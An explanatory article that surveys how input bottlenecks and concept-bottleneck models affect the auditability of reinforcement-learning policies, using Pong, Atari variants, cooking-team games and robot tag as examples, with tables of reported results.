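# Do input and concept bottlenecks make learned policies easier to audit?

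## What an audit asks of a policy, and what a bottleneck is

Input bottlenecks and concept bottlenecks both restrict a machine-learning system so that people can inspect it more easily. An input bottleneck gives the system a few chosen quantities instead of everything its sensors record. A concept bottleneck leaves the input unchanged but adds a narrow layer in the middle, where the system must produce values for a short list of human-named concepts ("bone spur", "wing colour", "ball above paddle") and then compute its output from those values alone. Researchers developed concept bottlenecks for image classifiers and have since applied them to policies, the rules by which game-playing programs, robots and other automated agents choose what to do.

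### Policies, with Pong as the example

Most learned policies come from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. An agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. The policy turns each observation into an action, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the policy is typically a neural network because networks tend to perform well, but that people find them hard to interpret.

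The video game Pong is a convenient example because everyone can see what a good player should do. In the standard research version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right-hand paddle, a fixed program controls the left, and each tries to get the ball past the other. The agent observes a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 100,800 numbers per frame. It has six actions, but only those that move the paddle up or down make a difference. It receives a reward of +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing one. A game runs until one side has won 21 rounds, so the agent's total score lies between −21 and 21, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains.

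Ye and colleagues describe a game of Pong with seven numbers instead of the 100,800 in a raw frame: the ball's height relative to the paddle, its horizontal position, its speed in each direction, and the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

Programmers used to supply descriptions of this kind by hand. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) compared its agents with others that used hand-engineered features, in one case the locations and types of the objects on the screen. Its own agents received raw screenshots and had to learn to detect objects. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that until then researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate for games. The success of the pixel-based approach meant that designers no longer needed the hand-made list. But without it, people lost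 the one place where they could see what the agent was working from, which bottlenecks restore.

### Four audit tasks

Understanding a policy can mean several things, and a person can understand it in one sense but not another. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, sort existing evaluations by the definition of understanding each implies. Under these definitions, people understand a system if they feel that they do, if they have a simpler model that gives similar results, or if they can predict its outputs. They propose that to understand a mechanism is "to be able to fix it when it breaks".

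The feeling of understanding is the weakest evidence of these. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that self-reports show users' opinions but not whether an explanation is useful in practice. They want tasks with right and wrong answers. In that spirit, an audit consists of four such tasks.

One is prediction, which means saying what the policy will do in a given situation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people to pick an agent's next move or overall goal from a list, or to say what would have to change in the situation for the agent to act differently. They acknowledge that predicting the next move is a limited test, because people can sometimes guess a single move without much better understanding an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach a goal.

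Noticing a coming error is harder, since the auditor has to know both what the policy will do and what it ought to do. None of the five debugging measures that Gyevnar and Towers list tests this directly. For example, one of the faults that Rachum and colleagues plan to plant in their test agents is a temperature sensor in a data-centre cooling system that reads 5°C too high. The control rule may be sound for the temperature it receives. An auditor who can see the reading has some chance of catching the problem, much more than one who sees only the cooling settings.

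A policy can also act well for a bad reason. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that a Pong agent placed its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball correlate at above 99%. The agent scored well until the researchers hid the opponent, and then it played no better than chance. Being able to predict the agent's moves would hardly have helped to reveal this flaw, because someone who wrongly believed that the agent tracked the ball would still have predicted nearly all of them.

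The last task is to repair the policy and confirm that the repair worked. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use, and the resulting agent played properly whether or not the opponent was visible. Rachum and colleagues want to score each explanation method by having an AI coding agent use it to repair a broken agent, then measuring how well the repaired agent performs. They chose an AI coding agent for the repairs because of cost, and have so far published a design but no results. The choice of test will matter a good deal, because the faulty agent already scored high in ordinary Pong, so comparing its scores there before and after the repair would have shown almost no improvement.

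### The two designs

A concept-bottleneck policy has two parts in sequence:

action = f(g(s))

Here s is the observation. The concept predictor g maps s to concept values, and the action head f maps those values to an action. In a classifier, f outputs a category or a grade instead and is usually called the label predictor.

With an input bottleneck, a programmer supplies the values the policy acts on, for example by reading the ball's position from the game's memory, so they are correct. A concept bottleneck instead uses a network to estimate values such as the ball's position from pixels, and the estimates may be wrong. An auditor of a concept-bottleneck policy therefore has to check both whether the concept values are correct and what the action head does with them.

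A useful consequence of both designs is that the policy treats two situations the same way if they look alike in the narrow channel, however much they differ outside it. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses yes/no concepts such as "Paddle Location > 0?", and k of these can distinguish at most 2^k situations. Its selection method therefore keeps a concept if dropping it would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions.

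A toy Pong policy might use three concepts: the ball is approaching, the ball is above the paddle, and the ball is below the paddle. Its action head computes three scores and picks the action with the highest.

- up = 2 × above + approaching
- down = 2 × below + approaching
- stay = 2.5

With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the rule is easy to read. The paddle moves towards the ball if the ball is approaching and the two are not level, and otherwise it stays still.

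Now suppose the ball is approaching from above, but the concept predictor makes an error and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "approaching", 0.4 to "above" and 0.6 to "below". A model with soft concepts passes these probabilities on unchanged, while a model with hard concepts first rounds them to 1, 0 and 1. An auditor who looks at the screen can intervene, which means overwriting a predicted concept value by hand and letting the model recompute its output. Here the auditor sets "above" to 1 and "below" to 0.

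| | Approaching | Above | Below | Up | Down | Stay | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, as predicted | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | stay |
| Hard, as predicted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | down |
| Soft, after intervention | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | up |
| Hard, after intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | up |

The same misreading makes the hard model move the wrong way and leaves the soft model without a clear choice between up and down. Rounding discards the predictor's uncertainty, which was useful here. The intervention fixes both models, but the auditor has to edit both "above" and "below" to correct one fact. If the auditor changed only "above", the hard model's concepts would place the ball both above and below the paddle, and up and down would tie.

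A person can check the whole of this action head, since three yes/no concepts allow only eight combinations. Real action heads use more concepts. For Pong, Raman and colleagues start from a bank of 228 yes/no concepts and keep a quarter of them in their main comparison. Far fewer combinations occur in play than are possible, but there are still too many for a person to check in a table.

### Where the concept version comes from, and how to train it

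The idea dates from at least 2009, when Kumar and colleagues built a face recogniser, and Lampert and colleagues an animal classifier, that first predicted attributes and then used them to reach an answer. Networks trained directly from image to answer soon became more accurate than both. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, then training those units to match the concept labels, with a penalty for differences. The paper tested this on grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts and on telling 200 bird species apart from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

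Each training example has an input x, its true concept values c and the correct answer y. L_C is the error in the concepts, and L_Y is the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts.

- Independent training fits g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from true concept values and meets predicted ones only in use.
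- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f on g's outputs by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to the mistakes g tends to make.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much it costs the model to bend the concepts away from their labels for the sake of a better answer. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network, and as it grows the result approaches sequential training.

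A policy has no right answer y to learn from, so it learns from reward instead. Ye and colleagues describe the earlier practice as joint training, which adds a reinforcement-learning loss to λ times the concept loss. Their own method trains g on labelled images, freezes it, trains f by reinforcement learning, and repeats, which is close to sequential training in several rounds. They also trained a policy directly on true concept values, the counterpart of the independent regime, to get an upper bound on the reward.

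The choice of training regime also depends on whether the concepts are soft or hard. In the scheme of Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a hard model trains its two parts independently, while a soft model can use any of the three regimes. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that rounding discards useful information when the predictor's uncertainty about a concept helps predict the answer.

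The revived models were about as accurate as an ordinary network on x-rays but less accurate on birds. For x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418 with sequential or joint training and 0.441 for the ordinary network. For birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one kind of scenery in training and another in the test. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of images and the joint model 48.2%, which suggests that the concept layer made the model rely less on scenery. They warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily have this effect.

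Intervention drew the most attention. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by copying in the true labels from the dataset, without a radiologist, and they say that showing a benefit from working with a person would take more careful human studies. The bird results are even more optimistic, because they rest on the assumptions that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Later work on policies has mostly simulated the corrections too. Ye and colleagues, for instance, corrupt the concept values at random and then restore the true ones, and the reward recovers.

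Intervention did not always help, even with a perfect simulated expert. The independently trained x-ray model did best once all ten true values were in place, because its label predictor had learned from true values. Without any corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. In a joint model with λ set very low, true concept values slightly *increased* the error. This is probably the paper's most important result for an auditor, because it shows that the label predictor was using units named after clinical concepts for something else.

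### The promise, and where it could break

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the concepts should explain the output well because all information passes through them on its way from input to output. A person can read that information because the channel is narrow and its contents are named. If this holds, it helps with every audit task. The auditor predicts the action from the concept values, anticipates an error when a value is plainly false, finds a bad reason when the action head relies on the wrong concept, and repairs the policy by deleting that concept or correcting its value.

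A bottleneck might fail to make a policy easier to audit for several reasons. A permitted quantity can carry information about something else, as the opponent's paddle did about the ball. The concept layer can also carry more than its names suggest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a unit that predicts a concept can encode other information too. The action head can be unreadable even when its inputs are plain. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted a decision tree that plays perfect Pong from a short list of positions and speeds, but the tree has 769 nodes. Even if everything is legible, people may do no better at the four tasks. The restricted policy may also play so much worse that nobody wants to use it.

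## Limiting what the policy can see

The simplest way to stop a policy from relying on a piece of information is to withhold it. Designers do this in several ways, which differ in how much of the original observation remains and who decides what to keep.

### Features, object lists, masks and patches

With hand-chosen features, a programmer picks every quantity the policy sees, as in the seven-number description of Pong. A list of detected objects needs less tailoring because the same format works for many games. A detector, or a program that reads the game's memory, reports each object's type, position and perhaps velocity, though someone still has to decide which objects and attributes to include.

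Masks are images with most of the original content removed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) describes four kinds. An object mask blanks out the background and leaves the objects as they look on screen. A binary mask turns each object into a plain white rectangle. A class mask shades each rectangle according to the object's type. Planes put each type in a separate image, so a frame of Pong might become one image for the ball and one for each paddle. Networks built for images can use all four, but a person cannot read a mask as a short list of numbers.

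*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) presents an older design in which the agent's attention mechanism scores parts of the image by how much they matter and selects a small fraction for the policy to use. A person can then inspect the selected patches to see what information the policy had. The agents learned by neuroevolution, which improves networks through variation and selection, so it can handle all-or-nothing choices that gradient-based training cannot. They needed at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods.

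The patches give an auditor less assurance than they seem to, because the selector has to process the whole image to choose them. If it picked the top-left corner whenever Pong's opponent was high up, the rest of the network could infer the opponent's height without receiving any pixels of its paddle. A fixed rule for what to keep avoids this problem.

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, ask whether a network can learn from reward alone which variables to ignore, with a small change to its architecture and no extra training objective. If so, the designer would not have to choose them. But reward may be a poor guide to which inputs should be removed for an audit, because the network would probably keep a misleading input that helps it earn reward in training.

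### What withholding an input guarantees

Write x for the permitted inputs and h for something the designer has withheld. The policy computes the probability of each action a from x alone:

π(a | x, h) = π(a | x)

An auditor can rely on this without examining the network's weights, and further training cannot undo it, which is true of few claims about neural networks. The claim holds only if the policy has no memory and no other inputs.

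Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, used the same principle to make policies indifferent to where on the screen a scene takes place. Object lists usually give screen positions. In the game Asterix, the player might stand at (1, 0) with a cauldron to collect at (1, 5), and later stand at (3, 4) with a cauldron at (3, 9). The right move is the same both times, but the policy receives different numbers and has to learn the response twice. Derstroff and colleagues subtract the player's position from every object's position, which puts the cauldron at (0, 5) in both cases. Moving the whole scene by any amount b then has no effect:

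(p_object + b) − (p_player + b) = p_object − p_player

One study tested agents on ten Atari games with the picture shifted. A pixel agent lost 88% of its score, and two agents with ordinary object lists lost 50% and 44%. Agents with relative positions lost about 1% and 5%. The shift left their inputs unchanged, so these losses can only be chance variation between games.

A policy can work out a removed quantity from its other inputs. A relative list leaves out the player's own position on the screen, but many games contain objects that never move. If a platform is always at height 100 and the list places it 30 above the player, then the player is at height 70. Derstroff and colleagues say such landmarks are why discarding the position does little harm in most of their games. The same landmarks let a policy use the player's exact position even when an auditor wanted it removed.

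### How much a proxy lets through

Most proxies are imperfect, and we can calculate how much they reveal. Suppose h records whether the ball is in the upper or lower half of the screen, and the two are equally likely. The designer withholds h but permits x, which records whether the opponent's paddle is in the upper half. The values of x and h match 99% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions.

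Without x, the uncertainty about h is exactly 1 bit. With x, a 1% chance of error remains, and the uncertainty is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits

The permitted input therefore carries about 0.92 of the 1 bit of information about the ball's position, so withholding that position removes only 8% of the information. A policy that used the paddle's position in place of the ball's would be wrong one time in a hundred.

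The amount falls quickly as the match gets worse. An input that agrees with h 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that agrees 75% of the time carries 0.19. But if three inputs each match h 90% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote matches it 97% of the time. An auditor who checked the permitted inputs one at a time would underestimate what they reveal together.

These figures are upper limits, because the policy cannot extract more about h than x contains and may well use less. They also depend on the situations used to measure the match. For example, the opponent's paddle predicts the ball very well, but stops doing so when someone changes how the opponent moves.

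A proxy can also enter while the detector is building the list. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot might learn to infer the cup's position from the bowl. If that happened inside the detector, the list would contain an entry labelled "cup position" that actually gave the bowl's position. The Atari experiments mostly avoid this problem by taking positions from the game's memory, but a kitchen robot has no such source.

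### Memory puts things back

If a designer withholds the opponent's paddle in Pong and supplies only the ball and the player's own paddle, the ball's position in a single frame reveals little about the opponent. Two successive frames also give the ball's direction, and if the ball is coming back from the opponent's side, tracing its path backwards shows how high the opponent's paddle was when it hit the ball. A velocity input allows the same inference, since it is usually the difference between two positions.

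Atari agents commonly receive the last four frames together. Blüml and colleagues suggest that some of their agents used these frames to cope in Skiing, where a binary mask hides which way the skier is facing. Those agents scored −3,264, almost the same as the −3,204 scored by agents that received ordinary pixels.

A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, can hold such evidence for much longer. The environment can store it too. In principle, a policy could leave its paddle slightly higher after a certain event, and the paddle's position, which is a permitted input, would then preserve a trace of that event. An auditor therefore has to apply the guarantee to the whole history of permitted inputs, because the policy is guaranteed to treat two situations the same only if it has received the same inputs up to that point in both.

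### When more information makes a policy worse

History causes a different problem for policies that learn by imitation, which fit an expert's recorded actions instead of maximising a reward. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) notes that successive actions in such recordings are highly correlated, so an imitator that receives its previous action learns to copy it. If a driver repeats the previous action 95% of the time, a policy that always copies it will match 95% of the recording, but the car will never start to brake.

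de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. They found the effect in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. A common illustration involves a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so an imitator that can see it may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road the light stays off until the imitator brakes, and it never does. An imitator without a view of the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians and the traffic, and it drives better.

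More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the light would predict braking in those as well. De Haan and colleagues therefore recommend interventions, either letting the policy act in the environment or asking the expert what to do in chosen situations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes their procedure in two stages. The first stage trains policies for many hypotheses about which inputs cause the expert's actions. The second uses a few interventions to identify the right hypothesis.

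The problem has persisted. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It reports that the only general remedy, consulting the expert during training, is resource-intensive. Each case has otherwise needed its own fix, and according to the paper, nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some earlier work attributes the problem to feedback rather than causal confusion. In feedback, a policy's small errors take it into situations that the recordings do not cover.

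Under either diagnosis, an extra input can harm the policy even though the policy is free to ignore it. The designer can't use accuracy on the recordings to decide which inputs to leave out, because a harmful input improves that accuracy. The designer has to know what the expert was responding to, or let the policy act and observe how it behaves.

Reinforcement learning gives some protection against causal confusion, because the agent acts during training and loses reward if it waits for a light that only its own braking can switch on. It does not protect against correlations that hold throughout the training environment, such as the one between the ball and the opponent's paddle. The reward can also be a source of confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* describes work on three robot tasks in which a reward function learned from people's preferences reflected the wrong causes, even with large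 numbers of comparisons.

### Object inputs on altered Atari games

Blüml and colleagues tested how object inputs affect policies trained by reinforcement learning. They trained agents on twelve Atari games with six kinds of input: ordinary greyscale pixels, the four kinds of mask, and an object list. Each agent trained on the unmodified game for 40 million frames, with three training runs per input. The researchers then tested the agents on altered versions without further training. Some alterations were visual, such as recoloured objects, and others changed the game's logic, such as how the opponents move.

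On the original games, the mask agents matched or outperformed the pixel agents. They also performed well under visual changes, especially with binary masks and planes. This robustness follows almost directly from the design, since a red car and a blue car have the same binary mask.

Changes to the game's logic had much more mixed effects. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, altering the cars' behaviour greatly reduced scores. The same inputs led to very different results in Pong and River Raid. One Pong variant has a "lazy" opponent that stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, and another makes the opponent invisible. In River Raid, the player flies a plane up a river while avoiding the banks, and the variant changes the river's layout.

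| Input | Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent | River Raid | Changed river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not reported | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| Object masks | 21 | 20.0 | 21 | 7,939 | 2,904 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 | 8,077 | 2,705 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 | 8,160 | 2,833 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 | 7,954 | 2,932 |
| Object list | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 | not reported | not reported |

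In the Pong tests, a more readable input did not reliably produce a better-behaved policy. The object list is the easiest of the six inputs to read, but its agents lost every round against a lazy opponent. All six inputs included the opponent's paddle, so every agent could take the shortcut of following it, though they differed in how much they did. Blüml and colleagues attribute the masks' advantage to the image network, which processes neighbouring pixels together and so favours the ball when it is close to the agent's paddle. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the network's effect, because the list agents also received two frames while the others received four. Results also varied widely between runs, with a reported interval of −1 to 20 for planes against the lazy opponent.

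River Raid shows the opposite problem. The masks hide the river banks, but the mask agents scored as well as the pixel agents on the original game. The layout did not change during training, so they could learn where the banks were by crashing into them. Presumably they recognised each stretch from the objects in view. When the layout changed, the mask agents kept about a third of their score, while the pixel agents kept 85%. The masks did guarantee that the agents could not respond to the banks, but this meant that they followed the old course and crashed into the new banks.

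Later work has improved the scores but has not settled the question. Derstroff and colleagues compared ordinary and relative object lists on altered versions of ten games, with one alteration per game. With a simple network, relative positions reduced the average performance loss from 62% to 7%. With a transformer, which compares the items in a list with one another, the loss fell from 30% to 4%. In the altered Freeway, all the cars stand still, which should make the game trivial. Agents with ordinary lists fell from 31 points to 8 or 0, while agents with relative lists still scored 32.

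Relative positions also helped in Pong with a hidden opponent. The simple network scored 18 with relative positions and −19 with ordinary ones. The proof about shifted scenes does not explain this difference, because the list still included the opponent's paddle, so the shortcut was still available. An auditor could not have predicted the difference by comparing the two lists. The pixel agent scored 17 with the opponent hidden, the same as in the ordinary game, so pixel agents evidently do not always use the shortcut either.

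The average losses also hide some failures because they exclude the best and worst quarters of the results. A collapse in one game out of ten may not affect them at all. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pixel agent and both relative-list agents lost around nine tenths of their score when moved to the second level. Yet the pixel agent's average loss across the altered games was just 7%, no more than that of the simple network with relative lists.

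Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, report that object planes substantially improve robustness, and that adding them to the raw pixels works better than pixels alone. Greater robustness does not necessarily make a policy's reasons easier to check. Combining planes and pixels may be sensible for performance, but it gives up the guarantee that a restricted input offers an auditor, because the policy again receives everything on the screen.

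Agents trained in the ordinary way remain brittle. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to make them easy to edit, and tested agents on altered versions of 15. The agents consistently performed worse, even when the alteration simplified the game. Delfosse and colleagues caution that some alterations change the objective or the best strategy, in which case a lower score is weak evidence that the agent relied on a shortcut.

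### Which audit tasks this helps

Restricting a policy's inputs helps most when an auditor is looking for bad reasons behind its actions. The auditor can rule out direct use of a withheld variable before running the policy, and can concentrate on proxies and the permitted inputs. Those still need to be tested by experiment, because a policy can learn to act for the wrong reason even when very few reasons are possible, as the Pong agents given object lists did.

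Limiting the inputs also makes one kind of repair dependable. If the auditor deletes an input and retrains, the new policy cannot use that input directly. Retraining is now fast in simple games. With object inputs, agents in *JAXtari* complete 100 million steps in under seventeen minutes on one graphics processor. An auditor can therefore delete each suspect input in turn and test the resulting policies on altered games, which is also the best way to find out whether a proxy has replaced the deleted input.

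People can use the guarantee to predict that two situations will get the same action, but not which action. A shorter list of inputs might still make the policy easier to predict, and researchers have tested this with models that use two or eight features.

Limiting what a policy can see does not generally help an auditor anticipate its errors either. The exception is when the auditor knows that a good decision depends on something the policy does not receive. In River Raid, for example, the auditor can predict from the list of inputs alone that the policy will go wrong once the river changes.

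## Training a policy to state concepts before it acts

When concept values can't be read directly from a source such as a game's memory, a policy has to learn to estimate them. To build such a concept-bottleneck policy, designers choose the concepts, find labels for them, train the concept predictor while the agent is still learning to act, and choose the type of action head that will use the predictions. Each choice affects what an auditor can later read from the concept layer.

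### Choosing and labelling the concepts

Practitioners mostly choose concepts by trial and error. Raman and colleagues describe them picking an initial list, training a policy on it, evaluating the policy, and revising the list. A concept is hard to judge on its own because its usefulness may depend on what the agent does much later. In one of their examples, a grid puzzle with a locked door, knowing the door's location helps only an agent that can first get the key. Their algorithm automates the choice, but only among candidates that a language model or people have already written.

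Labels are easy to get in a simulator. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of agents in three games, including one in which two cooks fetch tomatoes, fill a pot and deliver soup. At every step, the simulator supplied the true values of the concepts, which included each agent's position and orientation, what it was carrying, and how far the soup had cooked. The agents saw only their own position and orientation and an image of the five-by-five block of cells around them. When a teammate was outside that block, the predictor still had to estimate its position. An auditor should treat such a value as a guess from experience, since the agent couldn't see the teammate at the time.

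Some concept labels describe what the agent should do rather than what it observes. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Their "Target" concept names the opponent that a defender should pursue. The label starts as the nearest opponent and changes only once that opponent has been tagged, which is meant to stop defenders from switching back and forth between two equally distant attackers. A policy that outputs "Target: attacker A" has learned to predict which opponent this rule would pick, but that output doesn't show whether the action head will pursue attacker A.

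### One loss for reward and concepts

Grupen uses joint training, with a reward-based loss in place of a classifier's answer loss:

L = L_RL + λ L_C

L_RL pushes the policy towards actions that earn more reward. L_C adds up the errors in the concepts, using squared error for a position and log loss for a yes/no concept such as "carrying a tomato". λ again sets how much these errors count.

The concept loss depends only on the predictor g, so the weights in the action head f are trained by reward alone. Both losses train the weights in g, and they may push a weight in opposite directions. Suppose the reward loss would change one weight in g by +1 and the unweighted concept loss would change it by −0.5. With λ = 0.1, the combined change is 1 − 0.05 = +0.95, so the weight moves almost as far as it would under reward alone, and the concept estimate gets worse. With λ = 10, the combined change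 is 1 − 5 = −4, which improves the concept estimate but reduces reward.

A small λ therefore gives an auditor reason to doubt that the concept values still represent the concepts they are named after, while a large λ may prevent the agent from learning the task. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ between 0.01 and 10. Up to 0.5, the agents earned as much reward as agents with the same network and no concept loss. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and from 5 upwards it dropped to zero in every kitchen except the most basic.

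In classifiers, by contrast, raising λ brings joint training closer to sequential training, which works well. Grupen's explanation is that the concept term outweighs the reward signal. That seems incomplete, because Grupen also trained a version in which the reward signal never reached g, and it did about as well as the joint version. But that comparison used only the basic kitchen, where a large λ did the least harm. Agents in the harder kitchens may need a predictor trained partly on reward. If so, training the predictor on reward would help them play well but also make their concept values less trustworthy.

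Grupen kept concept accuracy out of the reward because an agent might otherwise learn to stay wherever the concepts are easy to predict. To check for leakage, Grupen replaced every predicted concept value with the true one during play in one of the games. Reward fell slightly, which suggests that the agents were passing a little extra information through the concept layer.

### Overwriting concepts to study a team

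Grupen used interventions mainly as experiments. If an agent coordinates with a teammate, its actions must depend on information about that teammate, so overwriting its concepts about the teammate should hurt the team. In a kitchen with two full sets of ingredients and tools, some teams divided the work and others cooked separately, and both approaches completed the task. Overwriting the teammate concepts made reward collapse in a team that divided the work but had no effect on a team that cooked separately. In a kitchen with a barrier down the middle, where the cooks had to pass items across, reward fell to nearly zero for every team.

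When Grupen overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time in the team examined, reward dropped only for the teammate's orientation. Unusual input values could have caused the drop, so Grupen repeated the test with orientations that the agents often encountered, and reward still dropped. When Grupen removed orientation from the list and retrained the agents, they came to rely on whether the teammate was carrying soup. The concept layer listed positions, orientations and ingredients throughout, but a reader could not tell from the list that the agents made so little use of most of it.

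Results from a second game, Clean Up, show that interventions are easy to misread. The agents harvest apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Under interventions, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, which looked like cooperation. Grupen then looked for interventions with similar outcomes and found a strong link between Agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of which way Agent 4 was facing, but none between Agent 1's and Agent 2's concepts about each other. Agent 4 was cleaning the river, and Agent 1 used both estimates to decide when to go for the apples that appeared where Agent 4 had been. Overwriting either estimate made Agent 1 lose its timing and collide with Agent 2.

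Findings like these would be hard to get from an ordinary network, which has no unit for "Agent 4's orientation" that a researcher could overwrite. Grupen could use the named layer to choose where to intervene, but getting the findings also required experiments with a simulator, many repeated games and a good deal of interpretation.

### Correcting concepts on real robots

Zabounidis and colleagues tested interventions as repairs. In their tag game, attackers try to reach a goal and the trained defenders try to tag them first. Besides "Target", the concepts are whether an opponent is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, and each opponent's relative direction and distance.

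One variant of the policy adds a side channel that also gives the action head unnamed values. Zabounidis and colleagues train these values to be uncorrelated with the concepts, but the side channel is still an obvious route for leaks. They call this variant "soft" and the version without a side channel "hard"; the terms don't refer to rounding. The table gives the share of games the defenders won. The last column shows the results when a program replaced every wrong concept value with the true one at every step.

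| Game | No concepts | Concepts and side channel | Concepts only | Concepts only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 51% | 83% | 84% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 55% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 32% | 78% | 86% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 10% | 25% | 95% |

The concepts helped a great deal in simulation, but they were designed by hand to contain what a good defender needs, and the policy without concepts had no comparable help. The side-channel variant was also at a disadvantage because it trained on only three of the five concepts, without direction and distance. A policy with the same three concepts and no side channel won 23% of the two-against-two games. The side channel therefore made up for part of the missing information, but the results varied widely between training runs.

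The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the concepts-only policy won only a quarter of its games. With corrected concepts, it won 95% of 20 games, which is good evidence that the predictor had failed while the action head still worked. Corrections did not help the side-channel variant, which won 10% of its games without them and none with them. It had no concept units for direction and distance, so nobody could correct its estimates of them.

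The result is less impressive as a repair, because no person could correct every concept at every step. A motion-capture system was already tracking the robots, so the designers could have computed direction and distance from its readings with simple geometry and passed them straight to the action head. The design would then have been an input bottleneck.

Correcting only direction and distance raised the win rate to 80%, but correcting range and target as well, without correcting strategy, lowered it to 60%. Zabounidis and colleagues report that these extra corrections made the strategy predictions worse, presumably because the robots then moved differently. An auditor who corrects only some of the wrong values therefore can't assume that the policy will improve.

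The policy without concepts won more real games than either uncorrected concept policy. It won by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever the opponents did.

### Labelling hundreds of frames instead of millions

Grupen's agents trained for 25 million steps with labels throughout. A person labelling one frame per second without a break would need 289 days. Labelling a sample in advance takes less work, but the situations a policy encounters depend on its behaviour. Early in training, a Pong agent misses nearly every ball, so its frames include few long rallies. As the agent improves, it encounters situations missing from the predictor's training data, yet its actions depend on the predictor's output.

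Ye and colleagues designed their LICORICE algorithm for this problem. It works in rounds:

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps each frame with a fixed probability. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so labelling all of them would waste effort. With a probability of 0.1, the kept frames are ten apart on average.
2. Several concept predictors, trained on the labels collected so far, estimate the concepts in the kept frames. The algorithm requests labels for the frames on which they disagree most.
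3. The main predictor g trains on the enlarged set of labels and is then frozen.
4. The action head f learns from g's outputs by reinforcement learning. The resulting policy plays the next round.

This approach needed at most 500 labels for each of three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to open a door, and avoiding moving obstacles. It needed up to 5,000 for each of two Atari games, Pong and Boxing. According to Ye and colleagues, using fewer labels did not reduce performance.

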